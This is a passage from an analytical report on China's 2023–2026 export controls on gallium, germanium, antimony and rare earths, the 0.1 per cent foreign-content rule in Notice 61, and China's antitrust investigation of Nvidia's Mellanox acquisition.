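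This is the clearest of the four cases by the tests of retaliation. China issued the notice one day after the United States restricted the same industry, and applied it only to the United States. MOFCOM still cited national security and non-proliferation, but Global Times reported that its spokesperson, in giving that reason, also complained that American conduct was undermining trade rules and harming companies. Officials very likely had the text ready and waited for an occasion to use it.

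The ban had little effect on direct trade, because American buyers had already received no recorded shipments of gallium or germanium directly from China for 16 months, and no antimony since September. With the notice, China openly acknowledged the policy and threatened intermediaries with legal action.

#### The suspension

MOFCOM suspended the second clause as part of the truce, on 9 November 2025 according to Global Trade Alert's database. The suspension was due to end on 27 November 2026, but on 24 November MOFCOM extended it to 27 January 2027, as reported in Xinhua's *China continues suspending part of control measures on dual-use items export* (2026). MOFCOM has never suspended the first clause, which remains in place according to Global Times' *China extends suspension of dual-use item export control on strategic metals* (2026).

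An American firm can therefore buy Chinese gallium today if it is a civilian user and its supplier gets an ordinary licence. Bonnie Glaser of the German Marshall Fund, a Washington research organisation, said in Alaska Native News' *China extends suspension period for its ban on export of critical minerals* (2026) that China has paused the restrictions specific to the United States but kept its licensing system. She noted that the suspension's new end date roughly matches that of the tariff truce, 10 January.

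The reversibility test gives different results for the two clauses. China suspended the second as part of a wider bargain while the US package of December 2024 was still in force, and a Chinese trade researcher quoted by Global Times called the extension a sign of "goodwill and flexibility". Governments do not usually relax a real security control as a gesture of goodwill, so the second clause looks like leverage, though it may have had other purposes too. The first clause has so far stayed in force, as one would expect of a rule meant to keep materials from a rival's armed forces.

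In December 2025, a month into the suspension, China's exports of wrought germanium to all countries were still 69 per cent lower than a year earlier, according to Asian Metal's *Monthly Germanium Market Report Feb 2026* (2026).

### Export volumes and prices

Wachtmeister compared average monthly exports before and after each control, up to October 2025, leaving out the first few months of disruption. His price figures are for peak European prices, not averages.

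| Material | Licence required from | Change in Chinese exports, all destinations | Peak rise in European price |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gallium, raw metal | 1 August 2023 | −66% | 365% |
| Germanium, wrought | 1 August 2023 | −60% | 400% |
| Graphite, natural | 1 December 2023 | +2% | 15% |
| Graphite, artificial | 1 December 2023 | +19% | not given |
| Antimony, raw metal | 15 September 2024 | −94% | 437% |
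| Antimony oxides | 15 September 2024 | −80% | not given |

Gallium prices rose much less inside China than outside it, and from mid-2025 germanium prices slipped in China while they climbed in Europe. This gave Chinese manufacturers a cost advantage over foreign ones. Wachtmeister finds the size of the gallium price gap hard to explain, and suggests that Western buyers were stockpiling and paying extra for metal from outside China.

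The antimony figure overstates the effect of the controls because it starts from January 2023. By August 2024, when China announced the licences, Klochko's monthly average price was already $9.80 a pound, far above the 2023 average of $5.49. It rose to $18.10 in December and $27.50 in June 2025, nearly triple the August price, before falling to $20.30 in November 2025. The controls may account for most of the rise after August 2024.

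A licence requirement can have little effect on trade when officials grant the licences, as with graphite. In the first eight months of 2025, the United States imported 54 per cent more graphite anode material than a year earlier, and more than half came from China. Exports of some anode grades to the United States dried up in April and May, but American tariffs on Chinese goods had reached 145 per cent in April, so the stricter checks in the December notice may have played no part.

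### Rerouting through other countries

The United States obtained more gallium and antimony after China banned exports of them to it than before. US imports of gallium metal rose from 11 tonnes in 2024 to about 25 tonnes in 2025, at a price about 30 per cent higher, and imports of antimony oxide rose from 24,000 to 39,000 tonnes. By contrast, imports of germanium metal fell by two-thirds, to 7 tonnes, although imports of germanium dioxide, which in recent years have come largely from Canada and Belgium, increased. American manufacturers reported acute shortages of germanium in an April 2025 survey cited by S&P Global.

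Some Chinese antimony reached the United States through third countries despite the ban. A Reuters investigation carried by BNN Bloomberg, *How U.S. buyers of critical minerals bypass China's export ban* (2025), found that the United States imported 3,834 tonnes of antimony oxides from Thailand and Mexico between December 2024 and April 2025, close to or above the total for the previous three years. Neither country mines much antimony. Each has a single smelter, and Mexico's reopened only in April. Over the same period, both became leading buyers of Chinese antimony. One Thai subsidiary of a Chinese producer shipped at least 3,366 tonnes of antimony products to the United States in about six months, about 27 times as much as a year earlier.

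The reporters acknowledged that shipping records don't prove where the raw material came from. Levi Parker, who runs the American company Gallant Metals, gave more direct evidence. He told Reuters that he gets about 200 kilograms of gallium a month out of China. Agents buy it from producers, and a shipping firm sends it, labelled as iron, zinc or art supplies, through another Asian country. At that rate, one small dealer would cover about an eighth of reported US gallium consumption.

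American law does not forbid these purchases, so the risk falls on the Chinese side. In May 2025 China began a campaign against smuggling and transshipment, and serious offenders can face more than five years in prison. Parker wanted 500 kilograms a month but feared that larger shipments would attract attention, so enforcement was limiting the trade even if it couldn't stop it. Shipments from Thailand and Mexico do not account for the whole increase in antimony. If they had continued at the same pace all year, they would have supplied roughly a fifth of US oxide imports.

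### What a full cut-off would cost

Before China imposed the ban, USGS economists had estimated what would happen if China's net exports of gallium and germanium disappeared for a year. Their model first calculates the new world price, then how the shortage would spread through the American economy.

The price stage rests on elasticities, which measure how strongly buyers and sellers react to price. For gallium, the economists estimated that a 1 per cent price rise increases supply by 0.40 per cent and reduces demand by 0.53 per cent. If r is the new price divided by the old one, and s is the lost supply (after any release of stocks) as a share of what the world outside China was using, then

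s = r^0.40 − r^(−0.53)

In a complete cut-off, the price rises to about 2.6 times its old level. The first term is then about 1.46 and the second about 0.60, so s is about 0.86. Producers outside China replace 46 of the 86 percentage points of lost supply, and users go without the other 40. The effect on germanium is much smaller. Its price rises by 26 per cent and its supply falls by 5.5 per cent, because the rest of the world has more stocks and production.

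The second stage uses a table of what 405 American industries buy from one another. The model finds the pattern of output that stays closest to the one before the disruption without using more gallium or germanium than remains available. It assumes that US supply shrinks in the same proportion as that of other countries outside China, and that only part of each industry's output needs the metal.

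The estimated loss of US GDP is $3.1 billion for gallium, $0.4 billion for germanium and $3.4 billion for both together. The gallium loss is about 0.013 per cent of GDP, and nearly half of it falls on the semiconductor industry. The estimate for both minerals ranges from $1.7 billion to $9 billion, depending on the assumptions, and even the upper figure is a tiny part of the US economy.

The central case assumes, questionably, that after a full gallium cut-off, producers outside China would use practically all their idle capacity within the year. Much of that capacity is in Germany, Hungary and Kazakhstan, where plants stopped producing between 2013 and 2016, and USGS itself was unsure how quickly it could return. If those plants stayed shut, the loss would be closer to the top of the range.

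Prices also rose more than the model predicted. In the model, stocks fully absorb a germanium cut of up to 58 per cent, but exports fell by about 60 per cent and the European price rose fivefold at its peak. Gallium prices rose well above the level predicted for a complete cut-off, although some gallium was still leaving China. Hoarding may account for part of the difference. However, the United States avoided the gallium shortage that drives most of the predicted loss, because of smuggling, which the model omits. The model also leaves out foreign-made devices that could become unavailable, and GDP is a poor measure of the military effects of a shortage of infrared lenses.

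### Why a small market can matter

American imports of gallium metal were worth about $15 million in 2025, and the predicted loss from a cut-off is about 200 times that. In the model, higher prices cause only 6 per cent of the loss, and the rest comes from goods that factories cannot make. Nedal Nassar, who led the study, explained in Metal Tech News (2024) that these minerals are a small fraction of a product's value, but losing them can cost the economy billions.

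At $580 a kilogram, the 10 milligrams of gallium in a device would be worth about half a cent. If the price rose fivefold, the manufacturer would pay about two cents more per device and continue production, but if it could not get any gallium, it could not sell the device at all.

The small quantities involved also weaken China's hold, because they make the controls easier to evade and reserves cheap to build. A few hundred kilograms of gallium a month can be smuggled out labelled as art supplies. A year's US consumption, about 19 tonnes, would cost roughly $11 million at 2025 import prices, yet S&P Global reported in spring 2025 that the country had no strategic gallium reserve.

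## Rare earth controls and their reach beyond China's borders

China's leverage over foreign industry is broadest in rare earths, the 17 metals at the centre of the 2010 dispute with Japan. It restricted their export twice in 2025. In April, two days after new American tariffs, MOFCOM required export licences for seven of the metals, a requirement that is still in force. In October, ten days after BIS widened the Entity List, MOFCOM extended the controls to five more metals, processing technology and some goods made entirely outside China. China suspended this second round within a month, and most of it has never taken effect.

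### Why refining and magnets matter more than mines

Rare earths are fairly common in the Earth's crust but seldom concentrated enough to be worth mining. The Congressional Research Service's *Rare Earth Elements and U.S. Supply Chains* (2026) notes that even a high-grade deposit usually contains less than 10 per cent rare earths by weight, sometimes mixed with thorium or uranium. The ore holds several rare earths, which are so alike chemically that separating them is difficult and expensive. A refiner has to split the mixture into individual oxides, turn the oxides into metals and blend the metals into alloys before anyone can make a magnet.

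China's share of production grows at each step from mining to magnets. According to the IEA, an intergovernmental energy agency, China mined 60 per cent of the world's magnet rare earths in 2024, refined 91 per cent and made 94 per cent of sintered permanent magnets (those pressed and baked from metal powder). In 2005 it made about half of these magnets.

Mining rare earths does little to reduce a country's dependence on China if it cannot also process them. The United States was the second-largest producer of rare earth ore in 2025, with 51,000 tonnes to China's 270,000. Yet Johnston (2026) reports in *Rare Earths (Heavy)*, a US Geological Survey summary, that no American company produced sustained commercial quantities of heavy rare earths, the group with higher atomic numbers that includes dysprosium and terbium. The country imported all the heavy rare earth compounds and metals it used,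 and its terbium came entirely from China. New mines will not quickly end this dependence. The IEA projects that in 2035, existing operations outside China and their planned expansions will meet about half of the demand outside China for mined magnet rare earths, a quarter for refined ones and less than a fifth for magnets.

Magnets account for about 95 per cent of rare earth consumption by value. The strongest common type combines neodymium with iron and boron, and manufacturers often add a little dysprosium or terbium so that the magnet keeps its magnetism when hot, as in a car's motor. The IEA's *Supply concentration, export restrictions and declining investment* puts rare earths at around 40 per cent of a magnet's cost but less than 1 per cent of a vehicle's value. As with gallium, buyers can absorb a higher price but cannot finish their products if the part is unavailable.

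Chipmaking depends on rare earths mainly for its machines and materials. Motors with rare earth permanent magnets position the silicon wafer while a machine prints patterns on it. Other machines coat the wafer with a thin film by firing ions at a slab of metal, called a sputtering target, to knock off atoms that settle on the wafer. Some of these targets contain rare earths. Yttrium oxide lines the chambers where reactive gases etch the wafer, because unprotected walls would corrode and shed particles onto the chips.

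### The April 2025 licences

President Trump announced tariffs on imports from nearly every country on 2 April 2025. On 4 April, MOFCOM's *Announcement No.18 of 2025* (2025), issued jointly with the customs agency, required export licences for samarium, gadolinium, terbium, dysprosium, lutetium, scandium and yttrium. The rule covers the metals, their oxides and compounds, many alloys and sputtering targets, samarium-cobalt magnets, and magnets containing terbium or dysprosium. It applies to exports to every destination.

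The announcement cites national security and non-proliferation and does not mention tariffs. But China raised its own tariffs on American goods by 34 percentage points the same day, and BusinessWorld's *China has agreed to address US concerns over rare earth shortages* (2026) describes the licences as retaliation for the American tariffs. Those tariffs very probably explain the timing, which means that the most damaging mineral control China has put into practice was not triggered by a chip rule.

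Chipmakers were still exposed to the controls. The announcement gives the sputtering targets a customs code under the heading for chipmaking machinery and its parts, so the officials who wrote the list knew that the chip industry buys them.

The list leaves out neodymium and praseodymium, which make up most of the rare earth content of a typical magnet. The Mountain Pass mine in California already produces both. The list does cover terbium and dysprosium, which have far fewer sources outside China. Magnet makers who add small amounts of these elements for heat resistance can't easily leave them out, so the controls gave MOFCOM power over exports of heat-resistant magnets.

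### The magnet shortage of 2025

The April licensing requirements took effect on the day MOFCOM announced them, so magnet buyers had no time to stock up, whereas gallium buyers had been given a month in 2023. The ministry had up to 45 working days to decide on each application. An exporter who applied on 7 April, the first working day after the announcement, could therefore have waited until about 11 June without the ministry missing its deadline. Starting the controls without notice was enough to make exports collapse in April and May, even if the ministry refused no one, though officials must have foreseen this.

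Customs checks added to the delay. Neodymium magnets look the same with or without dysprosium, so officers probably held up uncontrolled magnets too. SMM's *General Administration of Customs Issues Announcement on Querying Suspected Controlled Goods* (2025) reports that on 16 June the customs agency set out how it queries exporters about goods it suspects are controlled. An exporter under query has seven working days to supply contracts, technical reports and similar documents, and the goods stay at the port meanwhile.

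Chinese magnet exports to the United States fell to 46.4 tonnes in May 2025, according to customs data in MiningMX's *China rare earth exports to US fall ahead of summit* (2026). The shortage affected carmakers first. Ford closed a Chicago plant for about a week that month, and Suzuki paused production of its Swift in Japan. The IEA reports that carmakers in the United States, Europe and elsewhere struggled to find magnets, and some ran plants below capacity or shut them temporarily.

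MOFCOM then began granting licences, and by August exports to the United States were back to about 590 tonnes, almost 13 times the May figure. Magnets made outside China continued to sell at a large premium. The IEA attributes this to buyers' concern about security of supply, which suggests they did not expect the recovery to last.

The April controls match the grievance poorly under the target test. European and Japanese carmakers lost supplies because of a dispute over American tariffs, which their own countries also faced.

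### The Affiliates Rule

Until September 2025 the American Entity List covered only the organisations it named, so a listed company could buy controlled goods through an unlisted subsidiary. BIS's *Department of Commerce Expands Entity List to Cover Affiliates of Listed Entities* (2025), published on 29 September, before the October round, automatically extended the restrictions to any company at least 50 per cent owned by one or more listed organisations. BIS made the same change to its list of military end users.

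The words "one or more" allow stakes to be added together. If one listed company owns 30 per cent of a Shanghai toolmaker and another owns 25 per cent, the toolmaker is restricted, even though neither owner controls it. A significant minority stake does not trigger the restrictions, but the American exporter must investigate further. Most of the rule took effect immediately, with some exceptions for up to 60 days.

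Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, described the rule as closing loopholes. For Chinese companies, it greatly expanded the list, although it added no names. Foreign suppliers had to trace the ownership of customers they had been free to serve the day before, and a cautious supplier might drop a customer whose owners were hard to identify.

### The October 2025 package

On 9 October MOFCOM published six export control announcements. It also put 14 companies on the Unreliable Entity List, according to Squire Patton Boggs' *China Expands Export Control on Rare Earth Minerals and More*. The announcements had different starting dates, listed in a Mayer Brown (2025) client note.

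| What China controlled | Start date |
|---|---|
| Technology for mining and refining rare earths and making magnets | 9 October |
| Chinese-made rare earth items passed on from one foreign country to another | 9 October |
| Holmium, erbium, thulium, europium and ytterbium | 8 November |
| Rare earth processing equipment and some raw materials | 8 November |
| Lithium battery and graphite anode items; superhard materials | 8 November |
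| Foreign-made items with Chinese rare earths or technology | 1 December |

The five added metals brought the number of controlled rare earths to 12 of 17. These five matter much less commercially than dysprosium or terbium. Erbium, for example, amplifies light in optical fibres, and its oxide sold for $46 a kilogram in 2025.

The technology controls threatened other countries' plans more directly. China had already banned exports of some processing technology in 2023. The new text, reproduced in ChemRadar's *China Imposes a Series of Rare Earth Export Controls*, barred Chinese citizens and companies from giving substantial help to mining, refining, magnet-making or recycling abroad without a licence. A Malaysian refinery could no longer hire a Chinese engineer to fix its separation line unless MOFCOM agreed. The US rule of October 2022 similarly restricted the help Americans could give Chinese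 chip plants. In both cases the government was trying to keep at home know-how that a competitor would need years to develop.

In remarks published in SMM's *The Scope of Rare Earth Items Subject to This Round of Controls* (2025), MOFCOM's spokesperson played down the package, saying that the range of items was limited and promising measures to make licensing easier.

### The 0.1 per cent threshold

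The part that alarmed foreign governments most was MOFCOM's *Ministry of Commerce Notice 2025 No. 61* (2025). It required companies outside China to get a Chinese licence before exporting certain goods they had made themselves, if Chinese rare earths accounted for at least 0.1 per cent of the goods' value. The rule covered magnets, sputtering targets, and parts, components and modules containing the listed magnets. Only the rare earths named in the notice count towards the 0.1 per cent, so neodymium does not, but dysprosium and terbium do. The test is

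share = (weight of listed Chinese rare earths × their price) ÷ value of the product

Suppose a South Korean company makes a $4,000 motor for moving wafers, and its magnets contain the equivalent of 50 grams of Chinese dysprosium oxide. Johnston gives an average 2025 price of $239 a kilogram, so the dysprosium is worth about $12. That is 0.3 per cent of the motor's price, and the company needs MOFCOM's permission to ship the motor to the Netherlands.

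A Dutch customer then builds the motor into a robot arm worth $50,000. With one motor the share is 0.024 per cent, and the arm can leave the country without a Chinese licence, but with five the share is just under 0.12 per cent and the arm needs a licence. If the price of dysprosium rose fivefold, an arm with a single motor would need one too. The notice doesn't specify which price to use, so two companies could reach different answers for the same arm.

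A complete $200 million lithography machine, by contrast, would need to contain $200,000 worth of listed rare earths to reach the threshold, or roughly 840 kilograms of dysprosium oxide. The rule would therefore usually not have covered the machine itself, but it would have covered cheap parts the machine needs to run, and a chip plant that can't replace a $4,000 motor has to stop the machine.

The Chinese magnet exporter gives the Korean company a declaration stating the share of controlled rare earths. The Korean company works out the share for its motor, applies to MOFCOM for a licence if necessary, and passes a new declaration to its Dutch customer, which does the same for the arm. MOFCOM treats the Chinese version of the application as definitive. The foreign-made goods need no licence if they are going to China, which gives manufacturers a small incentive to assemble there.

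MOFCOM would also have learned from these documents who the foreign factories' customers are, even if it approved every application. That would have added to the panopticon effect of Chinese licensing.

### Advanced chips and military AI

Under Notice 61, MOFCOM would "in principle" refuse applications to supply foreign military users, organisations on its control list or watchlist, and subsidiaries at least 50 per cent owned by them. It would likewise refuse applications for any use in weapons of mass destruction, terrorism or improving military capabilities.

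A separate clause provides for case-by-case review of goods used to develop or make logic chips of 14 nanometres or smaller, or memory chips with at least 256 layers. (The nanometre figure refers to a manufacturing generation, and smaller numbers are more advanced.) It also covers equipment, test machines and materials for making such chips, and research on AI "with potential military uses".

Unlike a ban, case-by-case review leaves the outcome to officials, who could approve a Korean memory plant in a week and let an American one wait for months. The clause would have applied to TSMC, Samsung, SK Hynix, Micron and their toolmakers, since all of them work beyond those limits. The AI part is vaguer because the notice does not define potential military use, and a general-purpose model that writes software or analyses images could qualify. A company building such a model might need Chinese approval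 for a component containing a few dollars' worth of dysprosium.

MOFCOM appears to have chosen 14 nanometres deliberately. In October 2022, BIS had set its own thresholds for Chinese plants at 14 or 16 nanometres for logic chips and 128 layers for NAND memory. MOFCOM was claiming a say over roughly the same class of factory that the United States had tried to stop China from building.

### How closely China copied the American rules

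Jones Day's *China Imposes Extraterritorial Export Control Measures Over Rare Earth Items* (2025) identifies Chinese versions of the American de minimis rule, foreign direct product rule and 50 per cent rule. The Chinese rules do resemble the American ones, but they differ in important details.

The American de minimis rule normally exempts a foreign product bound for China if controlled US content makes up no more than 25 per cent of its value. China's threshold is 0.1 per cent. American officials were in a weak position to complain because in December 2024 they had removed the exemption for some foreign chipmaking tools.

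A second clause of Notice 61, modelled on the foreign direct product rule, has no value threshold. The IEA understands it to cover listed items made abroad with Chinese technology for mining, refining, magnet-making or recycling. In CSET's translation, the clause seems to apply only if the items also contain Chinese rare earths, which would make it much narrower.

The American and Chinese rules differ mainly in whom they target. The American rules on foreign-made chips and tools apply when the goods are going to China or to particular listed companies. Notice 61 would have applied to trade between any two places outside China, so a German company selling magnets to a French one would have needed a licence from Beijing. The Chinese version of the 50 per cent rule, however, is narrower than the American one. It refers to subsidiaries of a parent that holds half the shares, and does not mention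 adding together the stakes of several listed owners.

China also has less experience than the United States in enforcing such rules, and it has no equivalent of the large American system for investigating foreign companies. It could still refuse to supply rare earths to a company that ignored Notice 61, and that threat would probably be enough to make a magnet maker comply.

The IEA estimates that if China enforced all the October controls, production worth $6.5 trillion a year outside China would be at risk, including more than $3 trillion in the car industry. That is the value of the exposed products, not a forecast of losses, since MOFCOM would presumably license most civilian trade and companies would find some substitutes. By comparison, insuring against a disruption with a stockpile that covers a year of exposed imports would have a net operating cost of about $200 million, the IEA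 estimates.

### Suspension, and supplies since

China suspended Notice 61 on 7 November 2025, according to ChemRadar's *Announcement of the Ministry of Commerce 2025 No. 61* (2025), as part of the truce that also suspended the Affiliates Rule. The next group of October controls was due to start the following day, so the measures with a November or December start date never took effect, and nobody has had to apply the 0.1 per cent rule. The suspension originally ran to 10 November 2026. The day before it was due to expire, MOFCOM extended it to 10 January 2027, according to AsiaOne's *China extends suspension of new rare earth controls until January* (2026).

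The suspension never covered the April licences, though the American account of the deal obscured this. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Strikes Deal on Economic and Trade Relations* (2025) reported that China would issue general licences for rare earths and other minerals to benefit American users and their suppliers, and called this "the de facto removal of controls China imposed since 2023". But MOFCOM decides who gets these licences and can stop issuing them. Johnston found that at the end of 2025 the April controls were still in effect and MOFCOM had begun giving general licences to selected exporters.

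By May 2026 the White House had lowered its claims. After a summit in Beijing, it announced that China would address American concerns about shortages of yttrium, scandium, neodymium and indium. S&P Global (2026) noted that Beijing's statements did not mention this. Aaj News' *White House gets small rare earth win* described the American statement as a tacit admission that the licensing system will remain in place.

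The worst shortage has been of yttrium, which is used in jet engine alloys, heat-resistant coatings and chipmaking equipment. In July 2026 the Taiwanese report *中國稀土禁令發威！氧化釔驚現 150 倍價差，西方半導體與軍工臨斷鏈危機* (TechNews, 2026) described a 150-fold price gap for yttrium oxide. A gap that size means the metal exists but buyers outside China can't get it. Exports to the United States did rise that month, according to *China exports to US rise of rare earth critical to aerospace sector* (Smith, 2026). In October Japanese officials and traders warned that a lack of yttrium could disrupt car, defence and chip production within months, according to *China Defends Japan Export Curbs Amid Yttrium Shortage Warning* (EconoTimes, 2026).

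Magnet supplies are much better than in spring 2025 but have slipped again. The August 2025 and July 2026 figures below are calculated from percentage changes reported by MiningMX.

| Month | Chinese magnet exports to the United States (tonnes) |
|---|---|
| May 2025 | 46 |
| August 2025 | about 590 |
| July 2026 | about 640 |
| August 2026 | 512 |

The consultancy Capital Economics interpreted the latest fall as a sign that China was testing the limits of the truce by slowing licence approvals. That may be so, but the August data alone are weak evidence for it. Exports to the United States were 13 per cent lower than a year earlier, while exports to Germany, which was not under special restrictions, were down 22 per cent. Exports to Japan, which was under special restrictions by then, were down 17 per cent.

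The longer record fits deliberate pressure somewhat better. *China's magnet exports hit record highs* (Hsiao, 2026) found that total magnet exports reached a record in the first half of 2026 while China held back supplies to the United States and, from January, to Japan. But rare earth exports fell 8.7 per cent by weight in the first ten months of 2026, according to the Russian news agency ПРАЙМ's *Китай сократил экспорт редкоземельных металлов на 8,7%* (2026). Selling more magnets and less raw material suits Chinese manufacturers, and gallium exports showed a similar pattern.

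The two presidents met again in Washington in September 2026. Afterwards the White House reported continuing work on rare earths "with the goal of ensuring shipment levels return to appropriate levels", as quoted in ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026). This amounts to a mildly worded complaint that China was not delivering what Washington thought it had been promised. The quoted goal does not include a tonnage, so it is hard to say when China would have met it.

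China has also acted against companies trying to replace it as a supplier of rare earths. In June 2026 it put ten American firms on its export control list, according to BOFIT (2026), a research institute of the Bank of Finland. They included MP Materials, which runs the Mountain Pass mine, and the processor USA Rare Earth.

### Reprisal, bargaining or a long-prepared system

The timing and content of the October package suggest that it was a reprisal. BIS published the Affiliates Rule on 29 September, and China's National Day holiday ran from 1 to 8 October. MOFCOM issued its announcements on the first morning after the holiday, no more than two working days after the US rule was published. Notice 61 also contains a 50 per cent rule, as the Affiliates Rule does. On 12 October a MOFCOM spokesperson complained that the United States had kept adding restrictions, including the Affiliates Rule,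 since trade talks in Madrid the month before.

The same dates make it very unlikely that the Affiliates Rule caused the whole package. Officials could hardly have drafted six announcements, with item lists and a compliance form, over a holiday week, and Notice 61 also needed the State Council's approval. Geopolitechs' *China's new restriction on rare earths* describes the notice as the first practical use of Article 49 of the dual-use regulation, which China had adopted a year earlier. The ministry's official reason was that foreign organisations had been passing Chinese rare earths to military users, and a government worried about this would want a rule on re-exports whatever BIS did.

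The 50 per cent clause is the part most likely to have been added late, because it is short and closely mirrors the American change. Even that is uncertain, because the US Treasury has used a 50 per cent ownership test in its financial sanctions for years, and MOFCOM could have borrowed the idea long before September.

Preparation explains why the rules existed, but not why China published them that week and shelved them a month later. Bargaining with the United States can explain that timing. Trump and Xi were due to meet in South Korea at the end of October. *China's New Rare Earth and Magnet Restrictions Threaten U.S. Defense Supply Chains* (Baskaran 2025), published on the day of the announcements, argued that the restrictions strengthened China's bargaining position before that meeting. The starting dates support this argument. The most disruptive controls were to begin on 8 November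 and 1 December, so the two presidents could meet first and Xi could offer to suspend the controls before they had cost Chinese exporters any sales.

It was a risky way to bargain, since Trump threatened an additional 100 per cent tariff the next day and the meeting nearly fell through. A government that only wanted leverage might have chosen something less sweeping. But it worked, because Washington suspended the Affiliates Rule in exchange and, of the measures already in use, China gave up only those that had started on 9 October.

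China kept the April licences, which work as a permanent system and let officials adjust pressure month by month. It suspended the October controls only for fixed periods, in exchange for concessions. Most likely, officials had prepared the October rules well in advance and released them when they did because of the summit, and the Affiliates Rule gave them a good occasion and perhaps a reason to hurry. Without the Affiliates Rule, China would probably still have published most of the package eventually, though perhaps not before the summit.

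## The antitrust case against Nvidia

Mineral controls hurt companies that buy from China, but Beijing can also use antitrust law to put pressure on companies that sell there, including Nvidia. On 9 December 2024, a week after the large package of US export controls, China's market regulator, SAMR, announced that it was investigating Nvidia over its purchase of Mellanox, an Israeli maker of networking equipment. SAMR had approved the purchase in 2020, with conditions. It announced a preliminary finding against Nvidia in September 2025 and has yet to publish a final one.

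### Why the deal needed Chinese approval

In March 2019, Nvidia agreed to pay $6.9 billion for Mellanox, which made equipment that lets servers exchange data quickly. Training a large AI model can use thousands of accelerators at once, and a slow network leaves many of them idle.

Neither company was Chinese, but SAMR's power to review a merger depends on the companies' sales. Under one of the tests then in force, a merger needed approval if the companies together sold more than 10 billion yuan (about $1.4 billion) worldwide and at least two of them each sold more than 400 million yuan in China.

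SAMR could not physically stop Nvidia from buying the Israeli company Mellanox, but it could punish both companies in China, a market they didn't want to lose. Nvidia had a recent warning in the American chip designer Qualcomm, which gave up its purchase of the Dutch chipmaker NXP in 2018 after waiting in vain for Chinese approval, and paid NXP a $2 billion termination fee. US authorities had cleared the Mellanox deal without conditions, and the EU and Mexico had also approved it, as Bera reported for Reuters. By early 2020 only China's approval was missing, and the companies had until 10 June to complete the deal.

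The regulator did have a competition argument. Akin Gump's *Nvidia/Mellanox* (2020), a law firm's note, reports that SAMR put Nvidia's share of the Chinese market for accelerators based on graphics processors (GPUs) at 95 to 100 per cent, and Mellanox's share of the Chinese market for specialised links between servers at 80 to 85 per cent. The two companies did not compete with each other, but SAMR was concerned that after the merger Nvidia could use its strength in one market to win the other. For example, it could refuse to sell chips to a data centre that did not also buy Mellanox's networking gear, and rival network makers would then lose customers even if their products were better.

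### Seven conditions, two of them confidential

SAMR approved the deal on 16 April 2020, almost a year after Nvidia first applied. It published five of its seven conditions. The first bars Nvidia from forcing Chinese customers to buy chips and networking gear together. *涉嫌违反中国反垄断法,英伟达被立案调查*, a report by 倪 in the Chinese edition of Global Times, says Nvidia also may not give worse service, prices or software functions to customers who buy only one of them.

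The second condition, which matters most to the present case, requires Nvidia to keep supplying its accelerators and Mellanox's equipment to Chinese customers on fair, reasonable and non-discriminatory (FRAND) terms. The other public conditions require Nvidia to keep its products compatible with those of competitors, keep certain Mellanox communication software open source, and protect competitors' confidential information by separating its chip and networking teams.

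Supply conditions like these are common in China. Clifford Chance (2022), another law firm, counted FRAND terms in seven of the ten conditional approvals that SAMR had published since 2020. Liu and Li (2025), in *Merger Control 2025*, describe a close parallel in the same industry, in which SAMR made the South Korean memory maker SK Hynix promise to continue supplying China when it bought part of Intel's business.

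The Nvidia decision also gave customers the right to buy and stockpile equipment for up to a year, which SAMR had never required before. Akin Gump believes that SAMR wanted to protect Chinese buyers against tighter American export restrictions. Caixin's *Beijing Puts Strings on Approval for Nvidia’s $6.9 Billion Deal* (2020) reported fears in the market that once an American company owned Mellanox, its equipment could end up on US lists of restricted products. The conditions look like preparation for restrictions similar to the chip rules that came two and a half years later, but they cannot have been retaliation for those rules.

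This was also the first merger decision that SAMR or its predecessor had published with parts removed, in this case the two confidential conditions. Akin Gump guessed that the reason was national security, because some of Mellanox's supercomputing customers probably had military connections.

The conditions had an unusually long minimum term of six years, during which Nvidia could not ask SAMR to remove them. That term ended in April 2026. The conditions remain in force until SAMR formally lifts them, according to a Reuters report published in The Jerusalem Post as *Nvidia agreed not to move key tech to US*.

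### The undertaking to keep technology out of the United States

On 2 December 2026, two committees of the US House of Representatives interviewed Nvidia's general counsel, Tim Teter, behind closed doors. John Moolenaar, chair of the House Select Committee on China, said in a statement that day (*Moolenaar*, 2026) that Teter had revealed a "secret agreement" with the Chinese Communist Party. He said Nvidia had agreed, as a further condition of the purchase, "not to onshore critical technology to the United States".

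Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, confirmed the next day that an agreement existed. When questioned in the Senate, he answered, "It wasn't a secret, it's a non-public agreement" (Shalev, 2026, *Huang Promised Beijing To Keep Israeli Tech Out of America*). Huang said Nvidia had wanted to keep Mellanox's engineers in Israel, where its staff has since grown from 2,500 to about 7,000. That explains why Nvidia would have found such a promise easy to make, but not why a Chinese regulator would have wanted one.

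Export controls may explain it, since American export law covers only some goods made in Israel. In 2020 an American semiconductor expert told Caixin that Mellanox's products might stay off the US lists because the company did its research and development in Israel. A promise to leave the technology there would have helped preserve that advantage, although BIS has since extended its controls to more foreign-made goods.

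Moolenaar did not say which technology the promise covered, where it had to stay or whether the promise is still in force. Reuters could not determine whether the promise was one of the two confidential conditions. Raw Story's *'Secret agreement' comes into view after Trump pal grilled by furious lawmakers* (2026) says it was, but cites only Moolenaar's statement, in which he does not make that claim. His wording also deserves some caution because he used the same statement to urge Congress to pass new export control legislation by the end of the year.

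CBS News' *Inside Nvidia's "secret agreement" with Beijing* cites Chinese corporate filings to report that the 2020 agreement helped state-controlled Chinese companies circumvent US export controls. According to Raw Story's summary of the filings, Mellanox equipment let Chinese companies link the weaker chips they could legally buy into powerful systems for training AI. Linking chips this way defeats the purpose of the controls but does not necessarily violate them. The filings also show that state-linked companies had Nvidia's H800, a chip adapted to comply with the 2022 rule, after the US banned its sale to China in October 2023, but they do not show when the companies bought it. Nvidia says it has always complied with export rules.

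### The investigation

In December 2024, SAMR announced that it suspected Nvidia of violating the Anti-Monopoly Law and the 2020 decision. On 15 September 2025, the regulator said its preliminary investigation had confirmed both violations and that it would investigate further, according to Xinhua's *China launches further probe into Nvidia's anti-trust violations* (2025). JURIST's *China finds Nvidia violated antimonopoly law in preliminary probe* notes that the regulator did not specify which conditions Nvidia had broken.

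The announcement came as American and Chinese officials began a second day of trade talks in Madrid. Bloomberg Government's *China Targets Nvidia Over 2020 Deal, Straining Trade Talks* (2025) described it as a surprise that increased the pressure on Washington. SAMR has since announced no final finding or penalty. The White House says China promised in the truce to end its investigations of American chip companies.

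### Two laws that Nvidia could not both obey

Nvidia has since said in regulatory filings that the preliminary findings are about how it followed American export rules, under which Chinese customers could get only weaker versions of its chips. Nvidia has an interest in this account because it shifts the blame to Washington, but the account fits the conditions, and SAMR has not publicly offered a different one.

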